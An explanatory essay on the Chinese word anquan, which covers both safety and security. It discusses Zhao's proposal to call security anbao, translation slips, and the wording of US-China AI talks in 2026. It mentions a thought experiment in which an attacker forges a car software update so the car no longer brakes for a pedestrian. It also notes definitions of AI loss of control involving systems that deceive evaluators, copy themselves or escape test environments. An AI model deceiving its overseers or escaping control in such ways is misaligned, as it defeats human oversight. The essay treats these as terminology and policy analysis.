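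In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("from second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, uses the Chernobyl accident as a metaphor for what AI policy must prevent. Weng's proposed bottom line includes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and fault tolerance, all of which a nuclear engineer would recognise. It also includes measures to stop the present generation from passing on energy consumption, "ethical debt" and social disintegration to later ones. It is much less clear how anyone would test for social disintegration than for fault tolerance, which an engineer can test by switching off a component.

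### What a single category gains and loses

A joint approach has clear advantages within a single machine. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee, including its steering and brakes, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A security team might have protected the radio as a computer while a safety team checked the brakes for mechanical and electronic faults, without either team asking what an intruder in the radio could do to the brakes. One person responsible for the whole car would have had a reason to ask, and could also have settled conflicts like the one over the ship's password before the design was finished.

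These are reasons to expect fewer gaps, but they don't measure the gaps. Wu Jiangxing's calculations concern components, and Wu Chao and his co-authors propose university courses. Neither work compares organisations with one team to those with two.

The disadvantages grow as the category gets wider. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* ("the logic of AI's influence on political security and the governance of its risks"), worry that AI may distance some users from mainstream ideology and weaken people's identification with the political system. They call for stronger human control over what algorithms recommend. In Chinese usage this is an anquan risk, even though it can arise without an injury, a broken component or an intruder. It threatens the political order, whereas the risks in Guide 51 are to people, property or the environment.

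Engineers have widened the category as well. *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* (Huang, Zheng and Shang, 2023) uses Wu Jiangxing's theory to discuss vulnerabilities in AI software, then extends it to "cognitive security", the protection of what people believe. The problems it lists include deepfakes, biased decisions, automated cyberattacks and a decline in critical thinking. The journal *Security and Safety*, founded in 2022 to bring cybersecurity and functional safety together, covers a similar range. Wu's 2026 editorial, *Opportunities and challenges of security and safety in AI-empowered ecological construction*, invites research on smart grids and on "public opinion governance".

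A single total of anquan incidents can hide a rise in one type. Suppose a city records 40 anquan incidents with its AI services in one year: 10 accidents, 10 cyberattacks and 20 cases of politically forbidden content, which Chinese content rules also make a matter of anquan. The next year it records 15 accidents, 9 cyberattacks and 6 cases of forbidden content. The city can report that anquan has improved because the total fell by a quarter, to 30, even though accidents rose by half.

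This is an argument for recording accidents and attacks in separate columns, and it doesn't require separate teams. To study how they interact, an analyst must be able to tell them apart. Supporters of a joint approach make this distinction themselves. Wu Jiangxing defines generalised functional safety as the ability to keep working under both random disturbances and attacks on internal flaws, and his point about internal failures with no attacker depends on the distinction. *Output difference feedback and system benefit control based dynamic heterogeneous redundancy architecture* (2025), which presents a variant of his design, separately reports a lower rate of successful attacks and a lower average failure rate. With only a combined figure, a designer could not tell whether a change had lowered one rate while raising the other.

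Other joint concepts also have parts that can be examined separately. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, divide resilience into robustness, defence, recovery and the ability to evolve. Liu and Xu use a broad, "comprehensive" concept of anquan, but they also want governments to sort and grade AI risks so that they stay clear about what they are dealing with and how to respond.

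It is not always necessary to know whether a fault is a safety or a security problem before responding to it. When one component's output differs from the others', Wu Jiangxing's system can replace that component before anyone knows why it failed, which is sensible if the component is helping to steer a car. Someone must still find the cause afterwards, because replacing a worn chip solves the problem, but an attacker who caused the fault may already be trying the next car.

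## The proposal to translate security as anbao

Zhao's paper, dated May 2026, proposes anquan (安全) or anquanxing (安全性) for safety, and anbao (安保) or anbaoxing (安保性) for security. Anyone who records accidents and attacks in separate columns would then have a heading for each. The suffix xing turns a word into the name of a property, so an engineer would work in anbao and assess a system's anbaoxing. The paper is in Chinese because the proposal is meant for people who write research papers, textbooks, glossaries and engineering documents in Chinese. A complete English version follows the Chinese text.

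### Why a missing word might matter

Zhao claims that a research community without a stable term for a subject finds it harder to index the subject, teach it, review work on it and write standards for it. Zhao does not claim that language determines what people can think, since an engineer can tell a worn brake from a hacked one without having a word for either problem. The argument draws on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's research on classification, which found that once a category enters an organisation's routine paperwork, it affects what people there notice, ignore and record.

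Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot and its requirements form has one field for anquan. The supplier fills it in with the rate of wrong answers about doses. Because the field is filled in, nobody notices that the form doesn't cover who can alter the model, even though everyone involved may know the difference between safety and security.

Several English terms become hard to tell apart, or hard to read at all, when both words turn into anquan. Zhao's glossary gives replacements.

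| English | With anquan for both words | Zhao's term |
|---|---|---|
| safety case | anquan lunzheng (安全论证) | anquan lunzheng (安全论证) |
| security case | anquan lunzheng (安全论证) | anbao lunzheng (安保论证) |
| AI safety | rengong zhineng anquan (人工智能安全) | rengong zhineng anquan (人工智能安全) |
| AI security | rengong zhineng anquan (人工智能安全) | rengong zhineng anbao (人工智能安保) |
| security-informed safety | anquan zhixi de anquan (安全知悉的安全), "anquan-aware anquan" | anbao zhiqing anquan (安保知情安全) |

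The glossary also needs a general word for security because, as Zhao argues, security is more than xinxi anquan (information security) plus wangluo anquan (cybersecurity). Zhao thinks that without a general word, subjects such as access control and the protection of products and models would have no clear place. Some of these do fit under information security. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches the confidentiality of information, whether over the network or by walking out with a disk. But a vandal who cuts a delivery robot's cables attacks a machine, and "information security" is a poor name for a fence that keeps vandals out. A general word would cover protection against both the theft and the vandalism.

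### A car with an altered perception threshold

Zhao's most detailed example concerns the safety case for an automated car. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The claim in this one is that the system has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario its engineers have identified. Reviewers would normally test this claim against the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which the engineers list dangerous situations and decide what to do about each.

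Suppose one scenario is a pedestrian crossing an unlit road. The car brakes if its perception software reports at least 50% confidence that the shape ahead is a person. In tests on unlit roads, the reported confidence is about 70%, so the car brakes and the engineers mark the scenario as mitigated.

The manufacturer sends software updates over the air, each with a digital signature that lets the car check where the update came from. An attacker bypasses this check and installs an update that raises the threshold to 90%. The software is still 70% confident that there is a pedestrian ahead, but the car no longer brakes.

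The hazard analysis had listed the right scenario, and the mitigation had worked. The attack is a security threat, but it also defeats a safety claim. Specialists call it a defeater, a doubt or fact that would overturn a claim in a safety case if it held.

If the review documents call the whole matter an anquan wenti (安全问题), an "anquan problem", Zhao expects that reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis covers enough scenarios. They might find the entry for the pedestrian on the unlit road, see that it lists a mitigation, and move on without asking for a threat model, evidence that the signature check works, or controls on software suppliers. Reviewers could still think of the attack, but Zhao believes the vague label makes this less likely.

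This is plausible when a checklist has a single line for anquan and reviewers read it before anyone has considered an attacker. It is less plausible once someone has described the attack in writing, because a reviewer who reads about a forged update is unlikely to mistake it for a worn sensor.

Car engineers can also describe the connection with existing terms. Li Yun (2020) warns that a failure of xinxi anquan can lead to gongneng anquan hazards, and gives the remote takeover of a Jeep in 2015 as the example. The warning appears in *智能汽车网络安全防护技术与实践* ("cybersecurity protection for intelligent vehicles: technology and practice"), a set of slides from a Guangdong company. It is clear to anyone in the trade, despite Zhao's fear that Chinese writers will be left saying that "anquan affects the anquan argument".

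The altered threshold is harder to describe this way. No part of the car has broken, so gongneng anquan, functional safety, is not obviously the right term. The car now performs too poorly to be safe on the road, which sounds more like yuqi gongneng anquan, the safety of the intended functionality, although the manufacturer never intended the new threshold. An author who only wants to say that the attack makes the car unsafe has to pick one of these technical terms or use plain anquan.

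### Why anbao and not another word

The obvious alternative to anbao is anfang (安防), which already appears in expressions such as wangluo anfang. Zhao rejects it because Chinese readers associate it with burglar alarms, surveillance cameras and door locks, which makes it too narrow for cryptography or the protection of a model's weights. Baomixing (保密性) covers confidentiality but not integrity or availability. Anquan fanghu (安全防护), "anquan protection", explains the idea but is too long to build other terms from. Zhao also mentions baohuxing (保护性), fanghuxing (防护性) and baozhangxing (保障性), which all relate to protecting or safeguarding, but gives no particular reason against any of them. One reason against baozhangxing is that the glossary already uses baozhang for "assurance".

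One advantage of anbao is that it is already used in public administration and diplomacy to mean protection against threats. In 2022, for example, the Chinese embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies set up an anbao mechanism to protect people and projects. The word also combines easily with other words, as in anbao gongcheng (安保工程, "security engineering"), and is close enough to anquan for readers to guess its meaning. Zhao does not mention a more technical precedent from the nuclear field, where the International Atomic Energy Agency uses anquan and anbao side by side in the Chinese title of its nuclear glossary.

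Chinese computer scientists tried to solve this problem more than twenty years ago, but Zhao does not cite their attempts. In *分布式系统安全保障新体系的研究* ("a new anquan assurance structure for distributed systems"), Li Zhongwen, Xiong Guangze and Li Lemin (2003) define safety as protection against a system's own defects and security as protection against malicious attack from outside. They write that neither can replace the other. They mostly keep the two English words in their Chinese sentences and use anquan for both together, but they still have to add, after a passage on messages between computers, that anquan here "obviously" means security.

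The same paper uses the Chinese term fangwei he (防危核) for a "safety kernel", a program that checks every command to a protected device. It would, for example, stop traffic lights from showing green in both directions at a crossroads. Fangwei means guarding against danger. Li Zhongwen, Chen Liang and Xiong Guangze (2006) explain in *基于防危核(壳)的安全关键硬实时系统响应时间的分析* (a study of response times in safety-critical systems) that they call safety technology fangwei to distinguish it from security.

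Their solution is the reverse of Zhao's. They give safety a new word and keep anquan for security, which fits the many laws and standards that already use anquan in that sense. But the title of their own paper uses anquan guanjian (安全关键) for "safety-critical". Yang, Lei and Xiong (2009), in *支持MLS的多层次嵌入式高可信软件架构* (on a layered architecture for trusted embedded software), still wrote of "anquan and fangwei" policies. Xiong co-wrote all three papers, so they are weak evidence that the word spread beyond one circle of researchers.

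Chen Huowang, Wang Ji and Dong Wei (2003) made another attempt in *高可信软件工程技术* ("high-confidence software engineering technologies"), published in *Acta Electronica Sinica* (电子学报), the same journal as both of Li Zhongwen's papers. They keep anquanxing for both safety and security but add a different modifier for each. Safety is kekao anquanxing (可靠安全性), "reliable anquanxing", the ability of software to run without causing danger or disaster. Security is baomi anquanxing (保密安全性), "confidential anquanxing", the ability to keep data confidential, intact, available and authentic.

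Both names are narrower than their definitions. Baomi suggests only secrecy, and Zhao objects to baomixing for the same reason. Kekao suggests reliability, which Chen and his co-authors list as a separate property. Software can also reliably do something dangerous. But a reader who has never seen either term can tell that they are two kinds of the same thing.

Commercial software does not follow Zhao's proposal. The online dictionary Multitran lists Microsoft's terms for mainland China, in which "Message Layer Security" ends in anquanxing, the word Zhao would keep mainly for safety. "Safety and Security Center" is translated as anquan zhongxin (安全中心), or "anquan centre". Multitran's Taiwanese list uses zixun anquan (資訊安全), "information security", in both names, so the centre's title there omits "safety".

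### Official names stay as they are

Zhao proposes what the paper calls a dual-track system, in which authors keep the official name of any law, standard or institution but use the new term in their own analysis. China's Cybersecurity Law, for example, remains the Wangluo Anquan Fa (网络安全法). An author discussing cybersecurity itself could write wangluo anquan once and note that the rest of the article will use wangluo anbao.

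Seven writing rules put the proposal into practice. Authors should give the English in brackets when they first use either term, as in "anquanxing (safety)". They should not use anquan alone to mean security in a title, an abstract or a list of keywords. A paper about the poisoned photographs that trained a delivery robot to ignore umbrellas would have anbaoxing in its title, and a paper about such robots breaking people's ankles would have anquanxing. A paper on both would have "anquanxing yu anbaoxing" (安全性与安保性). Zhao accepts the continued use of wangluo anquan in writing for the public.

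The rule about brackets would remove much of the ambiguity even if nobody adopted anbao. Li Zhongwen and his co-authors distinguished the two concepts in 2003 by writing "safety" and "security" in English. But brackets would not give Chinese authors a word to build other terms from, and a form or chart label that needs English in every field is clumsy.

Zhao also suggests that authors who adopt the terms cite the paper at first use, so that they don't have to repeat its argument and others can search the growing set of examples. This would also make it fairly easy to count how many authors adopt the proposal.

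Under the dual track, anbao would always mean security, but anquan would not always mean safety, because it would still mean security inside every official name. In the sentence "the system meets the wangluo anquan requirements and has good anquanxing", a reader has to know that the first anquan is part of a fixed term for cybersecurity and that the second means safety. The glossary also keeps the ambiguous xitong anquan (系统安全) for system safety, adding the English where necessary.

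### Three objections

Zhao answers three objections. The first, which Zhao considers the strongest, is that usage is already fixed in laws, standards, textbooks, and the names of academic disciplines and professional qualifications. Zhao replies that nobody has to rename anything. New papers, courses and project documents can start using both terms, and anbaoxing will die out by itself if it does not make communication easier. Zhao adds that established usage makes change more urgent, because an ambiguity in a template or database keeps causing trouble after people have cleared it up in one conversation.

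The first part of this reply is convincing, since a trial in a few papers takes little effort and needs no one's permission. The point about urgency is weaker because it assumes that the ambiguity does serious harm, which the paper needs to show. It also conflicts with the dual track, since templates and checklists often copy their headings from official standards, and Zhao would leave those names alone. The official vocabulary also keeps growing. The national standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, GB/T 46194, came out in October 2025 with xinxi anquan in its title. The history of fangwei is discouraging too, as it had a clear definition and appeared in a leading journal but did not become the general word for safety.

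Another objection is that anbao does not sound like a computing term. Zhao accepts this but points out that "firewall" came from construction, "sandbox" from children's play and "cloud" from the shape people drew in diagrams. The word's association with public security may even help engineers remember that security includes protecting organisations and society as well as finding bugs.

Anbao would have to replace anquan, a word that every Chinese programmer already uses. People did get used to odd words like "firewall" and "sandbox", but those named new things. The online dictionary entry *security (EN)* gives anbao for the guards at an event and anquan for the protection of computers, a distinction Zhao wants to change. The everyday word for a security guard, bao'an (保安), has the same two characters in reverse order. If an association with cameras and door locks counts against anfang, an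 association with guards should count somewhat against anbao. Zhao's better argument is that anbao has a wider range of uses, since it also appears in the names of treaties.

The last objection is that safety and security are too closely connected to separate. Zhao compares them to causes, symptoms and treatments in medicine, which affect one another but still need different names. Specialists who study how a security failure undermines a safety case, or who coordinate the evidence for both, must first be able to distinguish the two.

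This is the best of the three replies. Even engineers who want to merge the two fields tend to name each one separately first. *Protection architecture of endogenous safety and security for industrial control systems* (2023), from an industry alliance in Beijing, proposes "merging cyber security (CS) into functional safety (FS)", which would make no sense if both had the same name.

Engineers do need a distinction, as the reply shows, but they can make one without a new general word. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report on using safety and security standards together, names both subjects in each language of its title. The Slovenian title has a separate word for security, zaščita ("protection"), which is close to Zhao's solution. The German title uses one basic word for both, with Funktionale Sicherheit for safety and IT-Sicherheit for security.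 This evidently works, although German engineers, like their Chinese colleagues, have to narrow the word each time.

Using two words also requires decisions that a single word avoids. If a form has separate fields for anquan and anbao, somebody must decide which one covers deliberate misuse, because the direction and intent tests give different results. An incident form would also need a "not yet known" option.

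### What the paper does not measure

Zhao argues from definitions, the titles of standards, and examples such as the car with the altered threshold, which is a thought experiment. The paper does not measure errors caused by the word anquan. It does not count misread documents, identify an accident that followed from a confused review, or compare Chinese review teams with teams that work in English.

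English speakers also make the mistake in the example. Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep that researchers took over, had both "safety" and "security" available and still sold a car with this weakness. Having two words is therefore not enough to make an organisation ask both questions. The words may still help, since there might be more such failures without them.

An experiment could test the claim fairly cheaply. Researchers could give three groups of Chinese engineers the same safety case for a car and ask what further evidence they want. The first group's checklist would have a single heading, anquan. The second's would have anquan and anbao, and the third's would have the existing terms gongneng anquan and wangluo anquan. If the second group asked for a threat model much more often than the first, Zhao would have good evidence that the ambiguity matters. If the third group asked for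 a threat model as often as the second, car engineers would have little reason to learn a new word, though people working on chatbots might still want one because they have no equally settled pair of terms.

Published criticism of the proposal and papers that adopt it were hard to find as of early December 2026, although there may be some in Chinese academic databases or on discussion sites such as Zhihu. The proposal was only seven months old, which is a short time for a change in terminology. Zhao expects that researchers will need to use anbaoxing for several years before they can judge whether it sounds natural enough to keep.

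## Translating anquan between Chinese and English

A Chinese author can write anquan and leave open whether it means safety or security. An English translator has to choose, and the choice affects who reads the document and what they think it covers. Suppose a Chinese supplier offers a British hospital a chatbot with a certificate of rengong zhineng anquan. The hospital will probably send an "AI security certificate" to its IT department, which will look for tests against hackers, but an "AI safety certificate" to its doctors, who will want to know about wrong doses. The certificate may cover both hacking and wrong doses, or it may mainly concern forbidden political content.

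### Both words in one document

*A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* (2026), from a Chinese computing journal, sorts anquan problems by whether anyone can prove in advance that a system is free of them. The Chinese abstract uses anquan ten times. In the English abstract, two of these become "safety", five become "security" or "insecurity", and three have no equivalent.

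| Chinese abstract | Literal meaning | English abstract |
|---|---|---|
| anquan wenti de san ge cengji (安全问题的三个层级) | three levels of anquan problems | "three-levels of safety issues" |
| gongcheng shang ke jiejue de anquan wenti (工程上可解决的安全问题) | anquan problems that engineering can solve | "engineering-solvable security issues" |
| zhidu doudi (制度兜底) | an institutional backstop | "institutional safety nets" |
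| rengong zhineng anquan (人工智能安全) | AI anquan | "AI security" |
| wenming anquan (文明安全) | the anquan of civilisation | "civilizational security" |

Anquan wenti becomes "safety issues" in one sentence and "security issues" in the next. An English reader could conclude that engineers can solve some security problems but no safety problems, a contrast that is not in the Chinese. "Safety nets" does not translate anquan, so a researcher who counted "safety" in English abstracts to see what Chinese scientists care about would count one too many here.

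The variation may be only stylistic. Lin and colleagues note that English-speaking authors also sometimes use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably. Professional translators vary the word too. DigiChina's translation of CAICT's 2018 white paper refers to rules on "safety management" in the advice on law and tools for "security management" in the advice on technology. The Chinese is probably anquan guanli (安全管理) both times.

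TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in both Chinese and English. The English version mostly follows English usage, with "national security" but "personal safety". The resulting wording nearly reverses the intent test. Theft of a model and deliberate attacks on it come under "inherent safety risks", while a model's hallucinations and wrong decisions "pose security threats to users' personal safety". The heading above that passage mentions "economic and social security risks", meaning risks to the stability of the economy and society, though an English reader might take "social security" to mean pensions.

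### Translators' rules for anquan

One solution is to pick a default translation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, translated a white paper on AI standards by the China Electronics Standardization Institute, CESI (2019). According to a translator's note, the translation uses "security" wherever the choice is debatable. Xi Jinping's demand that AI be anquan, kekao, kekong (安全、可靠、可控) therefore becomes a demand for its "security, reliability, and control". Tsinghua CISS's bilingual glossary translates the same three adjectives as "safe, reliable, and controllable".

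A default translation is consistent, and readers who have seen the note can allow for it. But people often see only a translation's title or a quoted sentence, without the note. CSET also used "safety" instead in 2024, when it translated the title of China's testing requirements for chatbots as "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services", so a search of its titles for "security" would miss that document.

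*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes, notes that this title differs slightly from the official English one. The survey generally uses "safety/security" when translating its sources' titles. The slash is faithful to the Chinese but doesn't show which sense is meant, so the survey also describes what each body does, which is more useful. For example, CAICT tests AI outputs for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", which a reader could not have inferred from either English word.

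Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, says in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that it is sometimes unclear whether a policy document or industry paper uses *anquan* to mean safety or security. The article explains AI safety as human control over AI, and AI security as cybersecurity and the control of content. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine doesn't fit either description very well. Ding wants people to be precise about the context, but also thinks rules made for security can serve safety later. For example, Ding thinks the Chinese government could use its register of algorithms, introduced in March 2022, to regulate much more capable AI.

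An institution's English can also change while its Chinese stays the same. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) refers to "AI security governance" and counts unpredictability among the "security risks". Two years later, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), who work at the same centre, used "AI safety" in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* for a field that includes loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. The Chinese version of an article that Xiao Qian wrote for *Foreign Policy* in September 2026 uses *rengong zhineng anquan*, which could be translated as either "AI security" or "AI safety". Someone reading only the English might report that the centre had moved from security to safety, when it may only have changed its translation.

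### Renaming the British institute in Chinese

Translators into Chinese, by contrast, lose the distinction an English author makes between safety and security. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the news was the change of that one word. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which appeared before the change, gives two possible Chinese names for an AI safety institute, rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo (人工智能安全研究所) and rengong zhineng anquan yanjiuyuan (人工智能安全研究院). Both are equally good translations of "AI Security Institute", so in a literal Chinese report the institute would have the same name before and after the change.

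Using yanjiusuo for the old name and yanjiuyuan for the new one would add to the confusion. Both mean "research institute", but a yanjiuyuan is usually larger, so readers might think the British had expanded the institute.

The translator can put the English words in brackets, but this only helps readers who know the difference between them. Explaining the change is more reliable, but the explanation may repeat anquan, because "national security" is guojia anquan (国家安全). Readers would then be told that the institute has moved from anquan to guojia anquan. Naming the subjects that were to get more attention, such as crime committed with AI, is clearer. With Zhao's proposed term, the new name would be rengong zhineng anbao yanjiusuo, which at least looks different from the old one.

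Sometimes *rengong zhineng anquan* covers less than an English reader would expect. *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* ("does the AI cooperation mechanism lean towards the American approach?"), a September 2026 report in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, describes a foreign journalist asking China's foreign ministry this question. In the report's Chinese, the American approach covers only *rengong zhineng anquan* and a warning mechanism, while China's broader approach includes ethical guidelines and keeping AI under human control. The report thus treats human control as an addition to *rengong zhineng anquan*, whereas Sixth Tone uses "AI safety" to mean human control. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not use the Chinese phrase in his reply.

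### What Chinese companies meant by their pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed the rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo (人工智能安全承诺), a pledge published in Chinese and English. The Chinese name uses the single word anquan, while in the English text the companies promise tests to guarantee "AI safety and security". Using both English words keeps both meanings of anquan, but it may also suggest that the companies considered safety and security separately and made a promise about each.

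What they promised is in dispute. Alex Colville (2025), a researcher at the China Media Project, criticises a belief among Western researchers and developers that China now worries about the same dangers as they do. Colville's examples include two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Scott Singer sees the pledge as showing a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Matt Sheehan argues that rengong zhineng anquan, a loosely defined term in Chinese policy documents, has begun to include international concerns, especially about threats to human survival.

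Colville replies that the Chinese state puts political security first. In March 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released standards for generative AI that list 31 zhuyao anquan fengxian (主要安全风险), "main anquan risks", with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. The standards had been in preparation since at least February 2024, and ten of the companies that signed the pledge had contributed to them, so Colville thinks the standards are probably a fair guide to what the pledge means.

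Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models listed none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model listed some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

The chatbots' answers are evidence that political rules affect what users get, though they come from one question put to three models. They are not evidence about catastrophic risk, because a company can train the same model to avoid Uyghur politics and to refuse help with a biological weapon. An item's position in an official list is also weak evidence, because Chinese documents often put politics first by convention. The overlap between signatories and drafters can support either side. Two scientists who worked on the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan,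 so the same people may be working on two different problems.

Sheehan and Colville disagree less about how the term was used in the past. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Sheehan wrote in 2024 that when the Communist Party called for AI to be anquan, reliable and controllable, it had historically meant national security and China's own control over the technology far more than the technical safety of the systems. Sheehan claims that this is changing.

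Documents that advise companies show signs of change. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (2026), an interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao, reports that version 3.0 of TC260's framework names AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. But the framework is guidance, and an earlier attempt to bring such risks closer to the binding rules made little progress. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that TC260's work on testing generative AI had at one point mentioned "long-term risks" such as deception, but the first draft of the national standard based on that work did not.

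The binding rules also apply mainly to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China. This makes more sense if the main worry is what citizens will read than if it is loss of control, because a model that deceives its testers can be dangerous while it is still in the laboratory. On the evidence so far, Sheehan and Singer have a good case about the dangers that Chinese specialists recognise, and Colville about what the law requires.

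Decisions about particular models would be better evidence than more documents that mention catastrophic risk, since Colville accepts that Chinese scientists discuss it. Suppose a model answers every political question as the regulator wishes but also gives workable advice on growing a dangerous virus. If the regulator blocked its launch because of that advice, political security could not be the explanation. If the regulator knew about the advice and approved the model anyway, Singer's reading would be hard to defend. It would also help to know how much companies spend on each kind of test, and whether any rule requires them to test models that only their own staff use.

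### Glossaries for American and Chinese experts

Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that defining AI risk has become an area of international competition. Americans emphasise "frontier models", a term that draws attention to their own companies, while China calls AI safety "a global public good". If Dong is right, better translation will not remove the disagreement, but it may help people see what they disagree about.

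The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua CISS have been writing parallel glossaries as part of an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019. Each side defines the terms for itself so that the other can see what it means. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has no entry for safety, security or anquan, and neither does the first Chinese list, Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024) ("interim results of research on AI terms"). The Chinese list has 26 entries, from weapons to decision chains, several of which use anquan without defining it.

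The Chinese list includes part of what English speakers call security under other terms. Its entry for kekaoxing (可靠性), reliability, requires an AI system to have some ability to resist malicious attacks, and its entry for predictability also mentions attacks. The American entry for "reliable", taken from the Department of Defense, requires tests of a system's "safety, security, and effectiveness". An American and a Chinese negotiator could agree that military AI must be reliable without noticing that the Chinese term includes some protection against attack, while the American definition lists security separately.

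The two sides later exchanged 20 risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025 and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Both have since defined loss of control. Brookings defines it as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system can deceive them or copy itself. The definition in Part II of the Chinese glossary, by Li Qiang of the China University of Political Science and Law, requires only that the system departs from people's goals or that people cannot effectively oversee it.

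Departure from people's goals is a very broad test for loss of control. A chatbot that gives wrong doses is not doing what its makers intended, so it could count as out of control even though the hospital can switch it off at any time. It would not count under the American definition. Li also lists terrorists learning from an AI system how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons as a form of shikong, loss of control. Here, knowledge of weapons has escaped control, but the AI system may be working as its operators wish. English speakers would usually call this misuse.

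Li suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it equips or pays the group and also helps plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Under these tests, a company might have overall control of an AI agent that it built and set to work, but not effective control of a purchase the agent made without being told to.

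Even a bilingual glossary can contain translation errors. In one, the Chinese text warns that terrorists may acquire knowledge of weapons from AI if nobody manages the risk effectively. The English version says this may happen "without insufficient management", which means the opposite.

The Chinese glossary translates anquan hulan (安全护栏) as "safety guardrails" and defines them as software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. This software blocks data leaks and prompt-based attacks, among other things, so the term "safety guardrails" also covers security. American politicians use "guardrails" much more loosely, which became a problem in the autumn of 2026.

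### The words of the 2026 talks

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the first meeting, Trump posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) quotes both the post and, in English, Xi's welcome speech, in which he said that both countries have a responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good".

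Li Yan (2026), who directs a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, quotes Xi's remark in Chinese in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* ("the Washington meeting outlines a new way for China and the US to live with AI"). Xi used the verb guankong (管控), which combines managing with controlling, and spoke of doing it hao (好), "well". The English "manage" is milder than guankong, and "for good" describes a purpose, whereas hao refers to competence.

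Xinhua's Chinese report of the 24 September talks does not use anquan in its discussion of AI. Xi proposed discussing risks and benefits and preventing lanyong eyong (滥用恶用), "abuse and malicious use". The two governments then agreed on a channel for what Li Yan calls rengong zhineng shijian (人工智能事件), AI incidents. CBS News introduced the word "safety" in its English headline, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although the article refers to "AI-related incidents".

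"Incident" is the better word for such a channel because it does not require anyone to know the cause. Xiao warns that governments may find it increasingly hard to tell a technical fault from a deliberate attack, and may mistake one for the other in a crisis. If an American AI agent appeared in a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Washington might need to call Beijing before they knew whether a person had sent it there. Li Yan goes on to suggest a system for reporting anquan shijian (安全事件). Translating this as "security incidents" could lead readers to think that malfunctions need not be reported.

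The two governments even used different names for the technology. Early in the week of the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* (2026) reports that by the end of the week, Trump's administration was calling it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Guo Jiakun kept to "artificial intelligence". "Superintelligence" usually means a future AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses it for AI in general, on the grounds that "artificial" sounds fake.

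The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term. When asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that China "respects" the American tifa (提法), or wording, which does not commit China to using it. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* (2026) translates the ministry's Chinese answer accurately.

In Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi speaks about rengong zhineng (artificial intelligence), while Trump hopes for cooperation on chaoji zhineng (超级智能, superintelligence). In September, Xinhua had still used rengong zhineng when reporting Trump's remarks. A Chinese reader who did not know the background might think the presidents had discussed two technologies.

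This time Xi did use anquan, calling on both countries to fangfan rengong zhineng anquan fengxian (防范人工智能安全风险), to guard against AI anquan risks, and to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's English version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reads "prevent security risks associated with AI". The same day, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), though it may have been referring to a different remark. An English reader could therefore take Xi's concern to be either security or safety, depending on the website.

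Reports of Trump's account of the meeting also differ in wording. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "guardrails". HK01, a Hong Kong news site, reports that Trump told NBC both sides favoured at least some minimum xianzhi (限制), "limits". Xianzhi avoids the technical sense of hulan, which might have led Chinese engineers to think that the presidents had agreed on software filters. But it sounds stricter than "guardrails", since a limit may slow a car down, while a guardrail only keeps it on the road. Xinhua's report uses neither word. When NBC asked what the minimum was, Trump said that they had not discussed definitions.

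Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Xinhua's report mentions human control but nothing military, so combining the two accounts could overstate what China has publicly accepted.

### How to read a sentence with anquan in it

Four checks will often settle the meaning, or at least indicate that the author left it open.

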